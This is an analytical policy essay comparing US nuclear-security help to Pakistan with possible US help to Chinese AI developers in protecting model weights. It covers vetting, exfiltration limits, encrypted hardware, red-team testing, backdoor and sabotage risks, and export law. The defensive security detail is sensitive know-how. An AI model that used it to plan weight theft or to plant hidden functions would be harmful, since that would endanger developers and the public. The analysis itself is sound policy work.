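As the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan in 2001, American officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistan's weapons. They also had reason to worry about insiders, because two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that August and discussed bomb design, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2016). Musharraf's government did not know whether the United States would bomb Pakistan's nuclear sites if it refused to help against the Taliban, and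 he reportedly moved the weapons to at least six secret new locations. Pakistan was therefore probably already hiding its weapons from the United States when the American assistance programme began.

### What the programme supplied

The Energy and State departments designed the programme and paid for it from secret parts of the federal budget. The *New York Times* knew about it for more than three years but held the story until November 2007 at the Bush administration's request. The programme cost less than one per cent of known American aid to Pakistan in those years, and less than a tenth of what the Energy Department spent securing nuclear material in Russia.

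Much of the money paid for fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left secure areas. Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. The Sandia laboratory trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others (Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile*). The United States also helped Pakistan set up a system for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's system focused more on personal finances and religious attitudes than the version Americans had taught in Russia, which included tests for drugs and alcohol.

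Pakistan set three conditions: it would allow no intrusion it considered unwarranted, it would choose the technology, and the SPD would be the official recipient of all equipment. The Americans therefore handed over the equipment without learning where it went. American specialists could not visit the Pakistani sites or meet the people who worked there, whereas in Russia they had toured many sites, looked for weak points and then decided what each site needed.

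Squassoni, writing for the Congressional Research Service, had expected this. She thought even a visit to the outer fence would be too sensitive, and suggested that Americans explain how they guard their own sensitive sites. The Pakistanis could then look for weak points at their own sites. She also thought Pakistan might prefer to install commercial security systems, which would also be cheaper.

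### How well it worked

A former official who had worked on the programme told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". The training centre in Pakistan was due to open in 2007 but was far from finished late that year. Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, agreed that the Americans could see little of how Pakistan used the funds, but still called them "money well spent".

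Most American assessments were favourable. Two intelligence reports in November 2007 concluded that the arsenal was safe under current conditions, and Lewis judged the assistance a success "by most anecdotal measures". But Pakistan was making its own changes at the same time. In 2004 the world learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The scandal persuaded Pakistani officials that they needed better controls. An SPD official said that by 2015 the organisation had more than 25,000 people working on security and intelligence. American training and screening methods probably helped, but Pakistan was mainly responsible for building a force of that size.

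The favourable assessments were also about security in normal times. Gary Samore, who coordinated nuclear policy at the White House, said in 2011 that Pakistan had good programmes, but he worried that even the best measures might break down as tensions grew in Pakistani society.

### The legal case against sharing PALs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping or encouraging any country to get nuclear weapons unless the treaty recognises that country as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but does not qualify, because the treaty recognises only countries that tested one before 1967, and Pakistan first did so in 1998. Pakistan never signed the treaty, so the treaty restricted only the United States, and Pakistan was free to accept help.

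The treaty's negotiators meant "manufacture" broadly, which weakens the argument that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb. Better locks are also harder to separate from the making of the weapon, because engineers install the best ones while building the warhead. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani weapons scientist, said that Pakistan installed its own coded devices at this stage.

Squassoni found no public State Department opinion on what would break this promise. She thought the legal risk grew as assistance came closer to the weapons themselves. What Washington supplied fits this view, since it sent equipment with many uses, such as fences, but not PALs, which are used only to lock nuclear weapons. But officials told Sanger and Broad that government lawyers had considered even protective gear for the weapons programme illegal. If so, the administration must have found a more permissive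 reading for the equipment it did send.

The Atomic Energy Act was another barrier. One clause allows the president to share secret weapons data with a country that has made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, but only if the data is necessary to improve that country's weapons. When Congress wrote the clause in 1954, only Britain had made enough progress. The clause's purpose did not fit either, because the United States wanted to help Pakistan guard its weapons rather than improve their design.

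Lewis points out that determined administrations had got around such laws before, as Nixon's did for France. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because France first tested a bomb in 1960 and so met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state even though it had not signed. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had brought China's request to Washington in the 1980s, called the legal case against assistance "nonsense" and told Sanger and Broad that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this".

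Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs, a worry that had also applied to China. Lewis saw no need to give Pakistan detailed PAL designs, but suggested that the United States could share more information about safety and security by declassifying it, or by giving it to China or France on the understanding that they would make it available to Pakistan. Using China would have meant giving Beijing some of the information that Washington had refused to give it in the 1990s.

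### The fear of a kill switch

Even if the lawyers had agreed, Pakistan might have refused. Sanger and Broad report that Pakistanis suspected any American device in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off. The suspicion was reasonable, because a PAL is designed to stop a weapon from working, and its manufacturer could add a second code without telling the customer. Pakistani engineers could test an American lock repeatedly without discovering how it would respond to a signal they had never seen. Pakistan keeps its weapons to deter India, and it could not rely on them if Washington might be able to disable them during a war.

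Pakistan could have avoided this risk by taking only the idea and building the lock itself, as the Soviet Union had. Feroz Khan, who had served in the SPD, recalled that the Pakistanis wanted only the concept, while the Americans asked for details of Pakistan's weapon designs. The Americans may have needed these details to give useful advice, since how to fit a lock depends on how the weapon fires, but an intelligence officer would have asked for the same details. The negative guidance given to France had worked because French scientists described their designs first, and Pakistan's leaders were unlikely to let their scientists do the same.

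In 2003 rumours spread that the United States had supplied PALs after all. Pakistan denied it and said it had developed its own. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the SPD, called Pakistan's devices the "functional equivalent" of PALs and said that a country able to build nuclear weapons and missiles could manage a far simpler technology. Lewis doubts that they are equivalent. He infers from Pakistani descriptions that a pilot or missile crew enters a code from the cockpit or the launcher, which would make the device easier to bypass than a lock deep inside the warhead. Kidwai also left out any help with codes that Pakistan received from the Liaison Committee in 2000.

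### Would better locks make the weapons readier?

Aside from the legal and secrecy objections, some American experts opposed sharing PALs because Pakistan's army might come to trust the locks and stop storing its weapons in pieces during peacetime. Mubarakmand said in 2013 that Pakistan kept them in three or four parts at three or four locations. A thief who got into one of these stores might steal the nuclear material but would not find a bomb ready to use.

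Peter Feaver, an American political scientist who studies nuclear command and control, was among those who made this argument. He describes a conflict between two demands that every nuclear power makes of its weapons, that they always work when the leadership orders it and never work otherwise. Storing a weapon in pieces serves the second demand at the expense of the first. A lock reduces the risk of unauthorised use of an assembled weapon, which is why the United States could keep so many weapons ready. Squassoni likewise cites an observer who said that PALs make weapons more deployable, at a time when American policy was to keep India and Pakistan from deploying theirs.

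A common comparison is with seatbelts. A driver who feels safer may drive faster, which can offset some of the protection or put pedestrians in more danger. Whether cars would be safer without seatbelts depends on how much faster people drive with them.

The same is true of locks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pakistan assembles its weapons for ten days of crisis each year, and that a lock cuts the daily risk of unauthorised use by nine tenths. If the army still assembles the weapons for only ten days, the yearly risk also falls by nine tenths. If it keeps them assembled for 100 days, the yearly risk is the same as before the lock, and if it keeps them assembled all year, the risk is more than three and a half times as high. The lock also would not reduce other dangers of assembled weapons, such as a hasty launch that the leadership has authorised.

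Supporters of sharing replied that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway, and that this was when it would most need locks. Kidwai said that the weapons would be "ready to go in no time". Lewis considered a crisis the greatest danger, because relatively junior commanders might then have complete weapons in the field while the usual security routines were suspended. After gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, American officials told David Sanger they feared the attackers had wanted to provoke a crisis with India so that Pakistan would move weapons towards the front, where militants could seize them (New Age Islam's *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* (2009), which reprints his article).

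This reply is strong but not decisive. Kerr and Nikitin note that there were no reports of Pakistan fitting warheads to missiles or aircraft, even during the alerts of 2001 and 2002, so a crisis may not always lead to assembled weapons in the field. Locks also help less if commanders already have the codes, which Pakistan might distribute early for fear of losing contact with its units. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, has said that the unlock code for American long-range missiles was eight zeros for much of the Cold War.

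Pakistan received no American PALs, yet it later developed short-range battlefield weapons, which an army would have to send forward early for them to be useful. It did so mainly because India had a larger conventional army. But Pakistan also said it had its own locks, and confidence in them may have made the decision easier. This evidence does not settle the argument over sharing, but it favours the supporters, because fear of India probably affected how Pakistan kept its weapons much more than the quality of any lock did.

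Lewis worried that fear of the United States, rather than confidence in the locks, could lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a more dangerous level of readiness. If Pakistani officials came to believe that their talks with the Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might put the weapons on alert early in a crisis, before anyone could destroy or seize them. They might even keep a few assembled and off the books in peacetime. This risk applies to fences and training as much as to PALs, and so to the help that Pakistan actually received.

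### After the bin Laden raid

In May 2011 American commandos flew into Pakistan without its permission and killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad. After the raid, many Pakistanis asked whether the United States could also take their country's nuclear weapons.

That November, Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, had spoken to Kidwai soon after the raid. In the passage quoted by Daily Kos (2011), Kidwai promised to redouble his efforts to keep the weapons away from the Americans, and ordered more frequent movements. According to another extract, in Hot Air's *The ally from hell* (2011), the SPD preferred ordinary-looking vans in normal traffic to armoured convoys. An unnamed senior American intelligence official said that Pakistan had begun to move complete weapons this way, as well as parts.

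If the report was right, Pakistan tried to hide its weapons from American satellites by moving them in vans with few guards, which made them more vulnerable to the thieves the American programme was meant to stop. Goldberg told NPR, in an interview carried by WYSO (2011), that Pakistani officials were as concerned about an American attack on their nuclear sites as they were about jihadists.

Pakistan's Foreign Office called the article "pure fiction, baseless and motivated", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan dubs report of nuke vulnerability pure fiction*. The military announced that it was training 8,000 more people to protect the arsenal (Associated Press (2011)). The State Department also rejected the article and said the weapons were in safe hands, according to AFP's *US ‘confident’ on Pakistan nuclear weapons safety* (2011).

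Neither denial is very convincing. In 2009 the Foreign Office had said that Pakistan had never held talks with American officials about the security of its arsenal, although Musharraf and an SPD officer had both acknowledged some cooperation. The State Department had good reason to calm an angry partner, and American officials had admitted that they knew little about where the weapons were. But *The Atlantic* relied heavily on unnamed sources. Its claim that Pakistan moved weapons to hide them from the United States is easy to believe, since Pakistan had reportedly done so in 2001. The claim about complete weapons in vans is much less certain because it came from one anonymous official.

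There is little sign that ten years of help made Pakistan less suspicious of the United States. American actions outside the programme did much to sustain that suspicion. In 2007 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had secret plans to secure Pakistan's weapons if they were at risk of falling into the wrong hands (AFP, *US has secret plans to safeguard Pakistan's nukes*, 2007). Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said in 2010 that the United States had no intention of taking over the weapons. A Pakistani official told Seymour Hersh that nobody in Pakistan would ever give up total control of them, even after a coup (*Defending the Arsenal*, 2009).

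The programme may have reassured the Americans more than it reassured Pakistan. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said in 2007 that the United States was unlikely to intervene by force in a Pakistani crisis, because it had spent so much time working with the Pakistani military on nuclear security and thought the weapons were fairly secure. If he was right, the help made the United States less likely to seize the weapons, but did not convince Pakistan of this.

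Dalton and Perkovich (2011), in *Alliance is Unstable, Not Pakistan's Nukes*, thought the weapons were probably quite secure from terrorists, and that rebuilding trust might mean dropping the subject of nuclear security and working together on Pakistan's economy. Lewis had already proposed that Washington decide when its help would end, because each new offer of fences and guards would improve security less and raise more suspicion of an ulterior motive. Unofficial contact continues. In May 2026, senior American and Pakistani experts and officials met online to discuss fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own nuclear systems for ways they could go wrong (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, 2026).

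### A partner rather than a rival

Pakistan was not a rival of the United States in the way that the Soviet Union had been. Washington named it a major non-NATO ally in 2004, and it had received roughly $10 billion in American aid by 2007. Its weapons were meant to deter India, so Americans who worried about the readiness effect worried mostly about a war in South Asia. By contrast, if a rival such as China became bolder because its weapons were safer, the United States itself would be in more danger.

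A rival would also have fewer reasons to tolerate American help. Musharraf needed American money and goodwill but still kept the Americans out of his facilities. A government that receives no aid would probably insist on terms at least as strict, and Washington would find it harder to justify the spending to Congress.

A stronger country might be easier to help in one respect, though. Pakistan had to take seriously the possibility that American commandos would seize its weapons. A major power would have less reason to fear this, because an American raid on its arsenal would risk nuclear war. It would still have reason to fear spying and hidden switches, as Russia's preference for its own warhead monitors suggests, and would probably rather have advice it could apply itself than American equipment.

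## Which weight-protection techniques could be shared, and at what risk

American companies and researchers have already published the general principles of weight protection, so a Chinese developer that wanted only advice could find a good deal of it in English. How much more they could usefully share depends on the technique. Anyone can follow a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model, and explaining the rule reveals nothing about the company that uses it. A chip that keeps weights encrypted while it runs them takes years to design, and an American company that helped a rival build one would also help it build a better chip.

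### Five security levels

RAND grades weight protection by the strongest attacker it should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, and hackers who attack at random
- **SL2:** most professional hackers looking for an easy target
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees
- **SL4:** most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups
- **SL5:** most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority

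A developer must meet all the requirements of the lower levels before it can claim a higher one. Higher levels also require more layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies.

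American help up to SL3 would protect Chinese weights from criminals and terrorists, whom both governments fear. Going beyond SL3 would also make it harder for American intelligence to steal or tamper with Chinese models, and some officials in Washington would surely oppose that.

### Where American developers stand

Developers do not usually announce their RAND security level. None had done so at the time of *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, so the speaker could only estimate their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

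Anthropic has described its own measures in some detail. In May 2025 it adopted a stricter standard, ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. That month it also amended its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security must now cover insiders, and that the company wants the whole industry to reach SL4 and to guard against everyone up to the chief executive.

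The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the requirements, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The requirements are designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency contributed.

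Chinese engineers can read this draft as easily as Soviet diplomats could read about coded locks in an American magazine in 1961. But if the newsletter's estimate is right, American companies have practical experience only up to about SL3, so above that level they would be recommending measures they have not finished installing themselves.

### Staff vetting and two-person authorisation

Vetting is supposed to keep likely thieves away from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a developer sort every job into five grades of sensitivity. All staff would fill in a long form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the two highest grades, the developer would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

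Colleagues can also help spot insider threats. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Two-person authorisation limits the harm if vetting fails, because no employee can copy or move the weights alone. The SL5 draft also requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest grade. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to weights, and says it took the practice from other security-conscious organisations. A Chinese developer could do the same without help from American engineers.

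Vetting is harder to share because it depends on a country's records and laws. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a powerful state, and suggest that developers may need help from their government, which for a Chinese developer means the Chinese government. Each country's vetting is also partly a search for the other's agents, so neither would want to explain exactly what its investigators look for, since an agent who knew the questions could prepare answers. A list of the people with access to weights would also show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit.

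Companies can share the lessons of their mistakes more freely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. Any developer that hires outside firms to label data could learn from this, and Anthropic lost little by publishing it after fixing the vulnerability.

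### Fewer copies and narrower access

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a model, so RAND wants developers to keep few copies and know where they all are. SL2 requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. The speaker in *Security* said that some researchers still kept weights on laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to decline. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2.

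At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few central stores. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies, and no more than 50 should have direct access, on a network with no outside connections. Some of the experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that cutting it so far was unnecessary or impossible.

Everyone else, including customers, uses the model through software that returns its output without exposing its weights. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic said that employees who needed more access would get it only temporarily, after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming their identity with a hardware key.

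These ideas are public and simple, but applying them disrupts research. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings give the researcher full access to the weights, so a developer has to replace or rebuild them. American engineers who helped with this would have to discuss how researchers work, which is risky. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that someone can give away a valuable research method in a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. American developers could avoid those conversations by publishing a finished tool for anyone to use.

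### Limits on outgoing data

A leading model is so large that stealing it takes a long time if the computers holding it can send data out only slowly. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the developer lets no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave those computers, copying the whole model takes about 1,000 days. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, and would have had nearly three years to notice the theft.

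RAND recommends a wide safety margin, because part of a model or a compressed version might still be useful. It advises developers to assume that the valuable part is no more than a tenth of the full size, which cuts the copying time from 1,000 days to an uncomfortably short 100. For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter limit, under which all outgoing connections together may carry only about 5 per cent of the model's size in a year. For the 1-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day, so copying even a tenth of the model would take two years.

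At SL4 the developer also enforces the limit in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more, so the limit would hold even if an intruder controlled every program on the network.

The technique suits a model that a developer keeps for its own research better than one it sells. A chatbot that sends 100 million answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, would send 200 gigabytes, or 200 times the daily limit in the example. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits could work without harming legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the problem by planning mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to do AI research. They say that a developer needs other controls if a model's necessary output is not much smaller than the model.

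The idea has been public for some time. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3, it explained why it was limiting outgoing data and said that doing so had forced it to learn how data left its systems. It did not publish the limits or what would trigger an alarm. An intruder could use those details, and a rival could use the limit alone to estimate the size of a model. If the rival knew that a developer followed the 5 per cent rule and had a limit of 137 megabytes a day, it could work out that the model was about 1 terabyte. American advisers who helped a Chinese developer set its limits would likewise learn the size of its models.

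### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only in a sealed area inside the processor. The chip creates a key there and never releases it. Before anyone sends it the weights, the chip uses a digital signature to prove its identity and show which software it is running. It then runs only software the developer has approved and releases only the model's answers. Someone who takes over the rest of the computer sees encrypted data.

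RAND's *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. They ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither is ready for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fall short, partly because their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Chip designers must add the missing features before they finish a design, so a developer has to request them years ahead.

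A general description would therefore not help a Chinese developer much. The United States would have to sell it finished chips or help a Chinese company design its own. Washington restricts both, because the chips that protect a model's weights can also train the next model. A separate security module would not completely solve this, since the processor still has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The Chinese developer would also have to trust identity keys that the manufacturer put in the chip, and might fear a hidden off switch, as Pakistan did with American locks.

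China may not need much help with weight protection. Thiergart and colleagues call two approaches promising, and one of them is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for the Ascend processors made by the Chinese company Huawei. An American draft standard thus already draws on published work about Chinese chips.

### Isolated data centres and checked suppliers

Under the SL5 draft, the computers that hold the weights have no connection to outside networks. They sit in a windowless area with interlocking doors, where at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside. Shielding around the equipment reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. If staff need to move more data between sites than the outgoing limit allows, they carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model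 across several distant data centres.

The draft also includes measures to stop attackers from tampering with equipment before it arrives. The developer tests a sample of its AI chips and keeps a list of suppliers. On each link between sites it installs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Much of this comes from existing American government standards, and the Chinese government presumably knows how to build a secure room. Help with a particular building would reveal more, because visiting engineers would see how many chips it held, how it got its power and where the guards stood. That information would be useful for sabotage as well as theft, and Pakistan kept American specialists away from its nuclear sites for similar reasons.

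Supplier checks are also awkward to share. RAND advises developers to avoid companies accused of espionage, and American and Chinese officials would each put many of the other country's companies in that category. Engineers could still share methods of testing equipment, but they would have more reason to keep their lists of trusted suppliers private, since a spy could use such a list to choose which company to infiltrate.

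### Findings from security tests

At SL3, a developer hires an elite outside team to try to steal the weights. The team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can also test what an insider could do. The team's findings are probably the most useful thing one developer could give another, but they also list the weaknesses in the first developer's security.

Developers could share test methods without sharing the findings. Experts consulted for a paper by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for the most demanding tests second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper says they could benefit if developers followed its advice. But a good specification would help a developer in Beijing find its own weaknesses without revealing anything about a system in San Francisco.

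Some findings are also safe to pass on indirectly. If the testers find a flaw in software that many companies use, they can report it to the software's maker, which can fix it for American and Chinese customers alike. Information about flaws in a developer's own system is useful mainly to attackers. The hardest cases are flaws that an intelligence agency has found and wants to exploit, because reporting them would protect the rival but end the agency's own access.

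### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks in joint work on AI safety. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere. It might help the rival to catch up. It might expose secrets about other sensitive technology. Or it might give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by putting a backdoor in a system that both sides use. They do not grade individual ways of protecting weights, but their four risks apply to them roughly as follows:

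| Technique | Advances AI generally | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Enables sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and two-person authorisation | No | No | Only through staff lists or vetting criteria | Very little |
| Fewer copies, narrower access | Very little | Possibly, through research tools | Research methods | If one side supplies the software |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | No | Model size and alarm settings | If one side supplies the equipment |
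| Encrypted hardware | Possibly | Yes, through better chips | Chip designs and flaws | Yes, through hidden functions |
| Isolated sites, checked suppliers | No | Very little | Site layouts and supplier lists | Yes, if visitors or equipment enter |
| Security tests | No | Very little | Weaknesses, if findings are included | Yes, if findings are included |

Exposure and sabotage are the more common risks of sharing these techniques. The risk of giving China better AI models is largely confined to chips and research tools. Exposure and sabotage both become more of a concern as the work moves from general advice to a particular system, and they affect both sides. An American who helps configure a Chinese data centre could plant something in it, and a Chinese engineer who learns how Americans configure theirs could look for a way in.

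The table leaves out the readiness effect, the risk that better protection will encourage a developer to build or use more dangerous models. Even the simplest advice could add to this risk.

### A shared standard for securing weights

Bucknall and colleagues think that protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, are among the safer subjects for rivals. They include standards for secure weight infrastructure. Each developer would keep its own measures secret, but countries would agree on a common technical framework. Three kinds of work could go into it:

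- joint research on cryptography for very large models
- ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without getting access to the weights
- common specifications for connecting AI systems to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys

Their precedent is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through which countries have agreed on requirements for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own systems secret. Their precedent for the outside checks is international inspections of nuclear material.

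The ISO precedent suits specifications. An engineer can publish how two devices should exchange keys without revealing any keys, and good cryptography stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works. A common specification would also let Chinese companies build their own equipment, so they would not have to trust an American product.

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low-risk because they mostly record common knowledge. That reasoning does not cover the rest of the proposal, since joint research produces new knowledge and outside checks might require a visit. When discussing verification, they warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn what security systems it uses, and they say a shared standard must stay general enough not to reveal weaknesses. A standard that only requires developers to limit outgoing data meets that condition but adds little to what RAND has published.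 To be more useful, it would have to include methods for choosing and testing a limit, which should be possible without publishing anyone's settings.

Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies still work well, but note that governments and companies often use standards to favour their own products. If a standard required a particular American security chip, for example, Chinese companies would see it as an attempt to sell them the chip.

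### Should the help avoid technology?

In his 2025 RAND commentary, Elmgren preferred to limit cooperation with China to less technical matters. He suggested discussing risk management, incident reporting, the experience of running a safety institute, and "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviour that should cause special concern. Even if talks now only repeated points of agreement, they could build relationships that the two countries might need in an emergency.

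His main objection to technical cooperation was that safety research can also make AI more capable. This matters for American export controls because any research that leads to more efficient models is especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. He also feared that China would put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into its armed forces, where a failure could start a crisis.

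He thought the United States could learn something too. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to design it. An exchange on how to report attempted thefts of weights could therefore benefit both sides. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance. They meant sharing among AI companies, other industry and governments, and did not specifically propose including China.

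Elmgren's advice, which separates technical from non-technical subjects, is sensible for AI safety as a whole but harder to apply to weight protection. A limit on outgoing data is technical but does not make a model more capable, while a report on a recent break-in, which is not technical in his sense, could show an attacker which defences failed. It seems more useful here to separate general methods from the details of particular systems. Bucknall and colleagues also favour some technical work, on ways to verify claims about AI systems, because much of it would not improve the systems.

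Avoiding technology might also defeat his own aim of building relationships between experts. If security engineers never discuss engineering, they will have little chance to learn whether their counterparts are competent and keep to the agreed limits. But he concedes that even non-technical help could encourage a developer to take more risks, and that concern applies to weight protection too.

### What American export law allows

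The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, are the main American rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. They generally do not apply to information published without restrictions on who may have it, although some encryption software is an exception. An American can therefore send RAND's recommendations or the draft SL5 standard to a Chinese developer without a licence.

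Private help can require a US export licence, depending on the subject, the recipient and the purpose. Under the export rules, an American can "export" technology by explaining it to a foreign national or letting them inspect equipment, even inside the United States. Advice about a two-person rule would rarely need a licence because the rule has nothing to do with any restricted product. Encryption and advanced chips are on the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List, so detailed help with them is much more likely to need one. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

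Whether sharing is legal can depend more on the recipient than on the subject. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans generally may not send even unremarkable technology without a licence. It added Huawei in 2019 and the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. An American engineer who gave either company unpublished advice about its security could break the law, even if publishing the same advice in a public guide would have been legal.

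Two exemptions might help. One lets Americans share certain technology with organisations on the Entity List while working on a standard they intend to publish, which would suit part of Bucknall and colleagues' proposal. The other, in the controls on hacking tools that took effect in 2022, covers technical information that people exchange to report a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack, though other restrictions may still apply if the recipient is on the Entity List.

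The law and the need to keep particular systems secret therefore both favour publication. The drawback is diplomatic, because a guide that anyone can download is not obviously an offer to China. American officials who wanted Beijing to treat it as one would have to say so and probably add something that needed a licence.

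## Chinese developers and the US–China talks on AI

An American offer to help protect model weights would matter only to Chinese developers that have secret weights. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and in 2026 the Chinese government began to discuss limits on the most capable models. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI that year, but press reports mention no offer to help protect weights.

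### Open and closed models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. Stealing them on launch day would have given a thief an eleven-day lead, and stealing them earlier would have been worth more, so even a company that publishes its weights has reason to protect them until then.

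Other companies keep some models closed permanently. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does not publish the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but only sells access to Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media described a disagreement inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who were more interested in income from selling access.

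Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders decided to publish its weights after DeepSeek became famous by releasing its R1 model. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to enter the American market, where people "just don't accept your API". American customers would rather run a Chinese model on their own servers than use an API to reach it on the developer's. Zhipu was still publishing in October 2026, when it released the weights of GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

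The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to the models. It also lets government offices, banks and the army run a model offline and train it further on classified data. The retrained versions would be secret, so the Chinese state may have weights to guard even when the original model is public, though the United States would presumably not want to help guard the army's versions.

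A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights makes little difference to China's security, because few have enough computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This argument is good against fears about the United States but weaker against fears about criminals, who can rent enough computing power to run a few copies.

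### Limits under discussion in Beijing

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, reports that the possible limits covered both open and closed models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, so they evidently thought Chinese companies had technology worth stealing.

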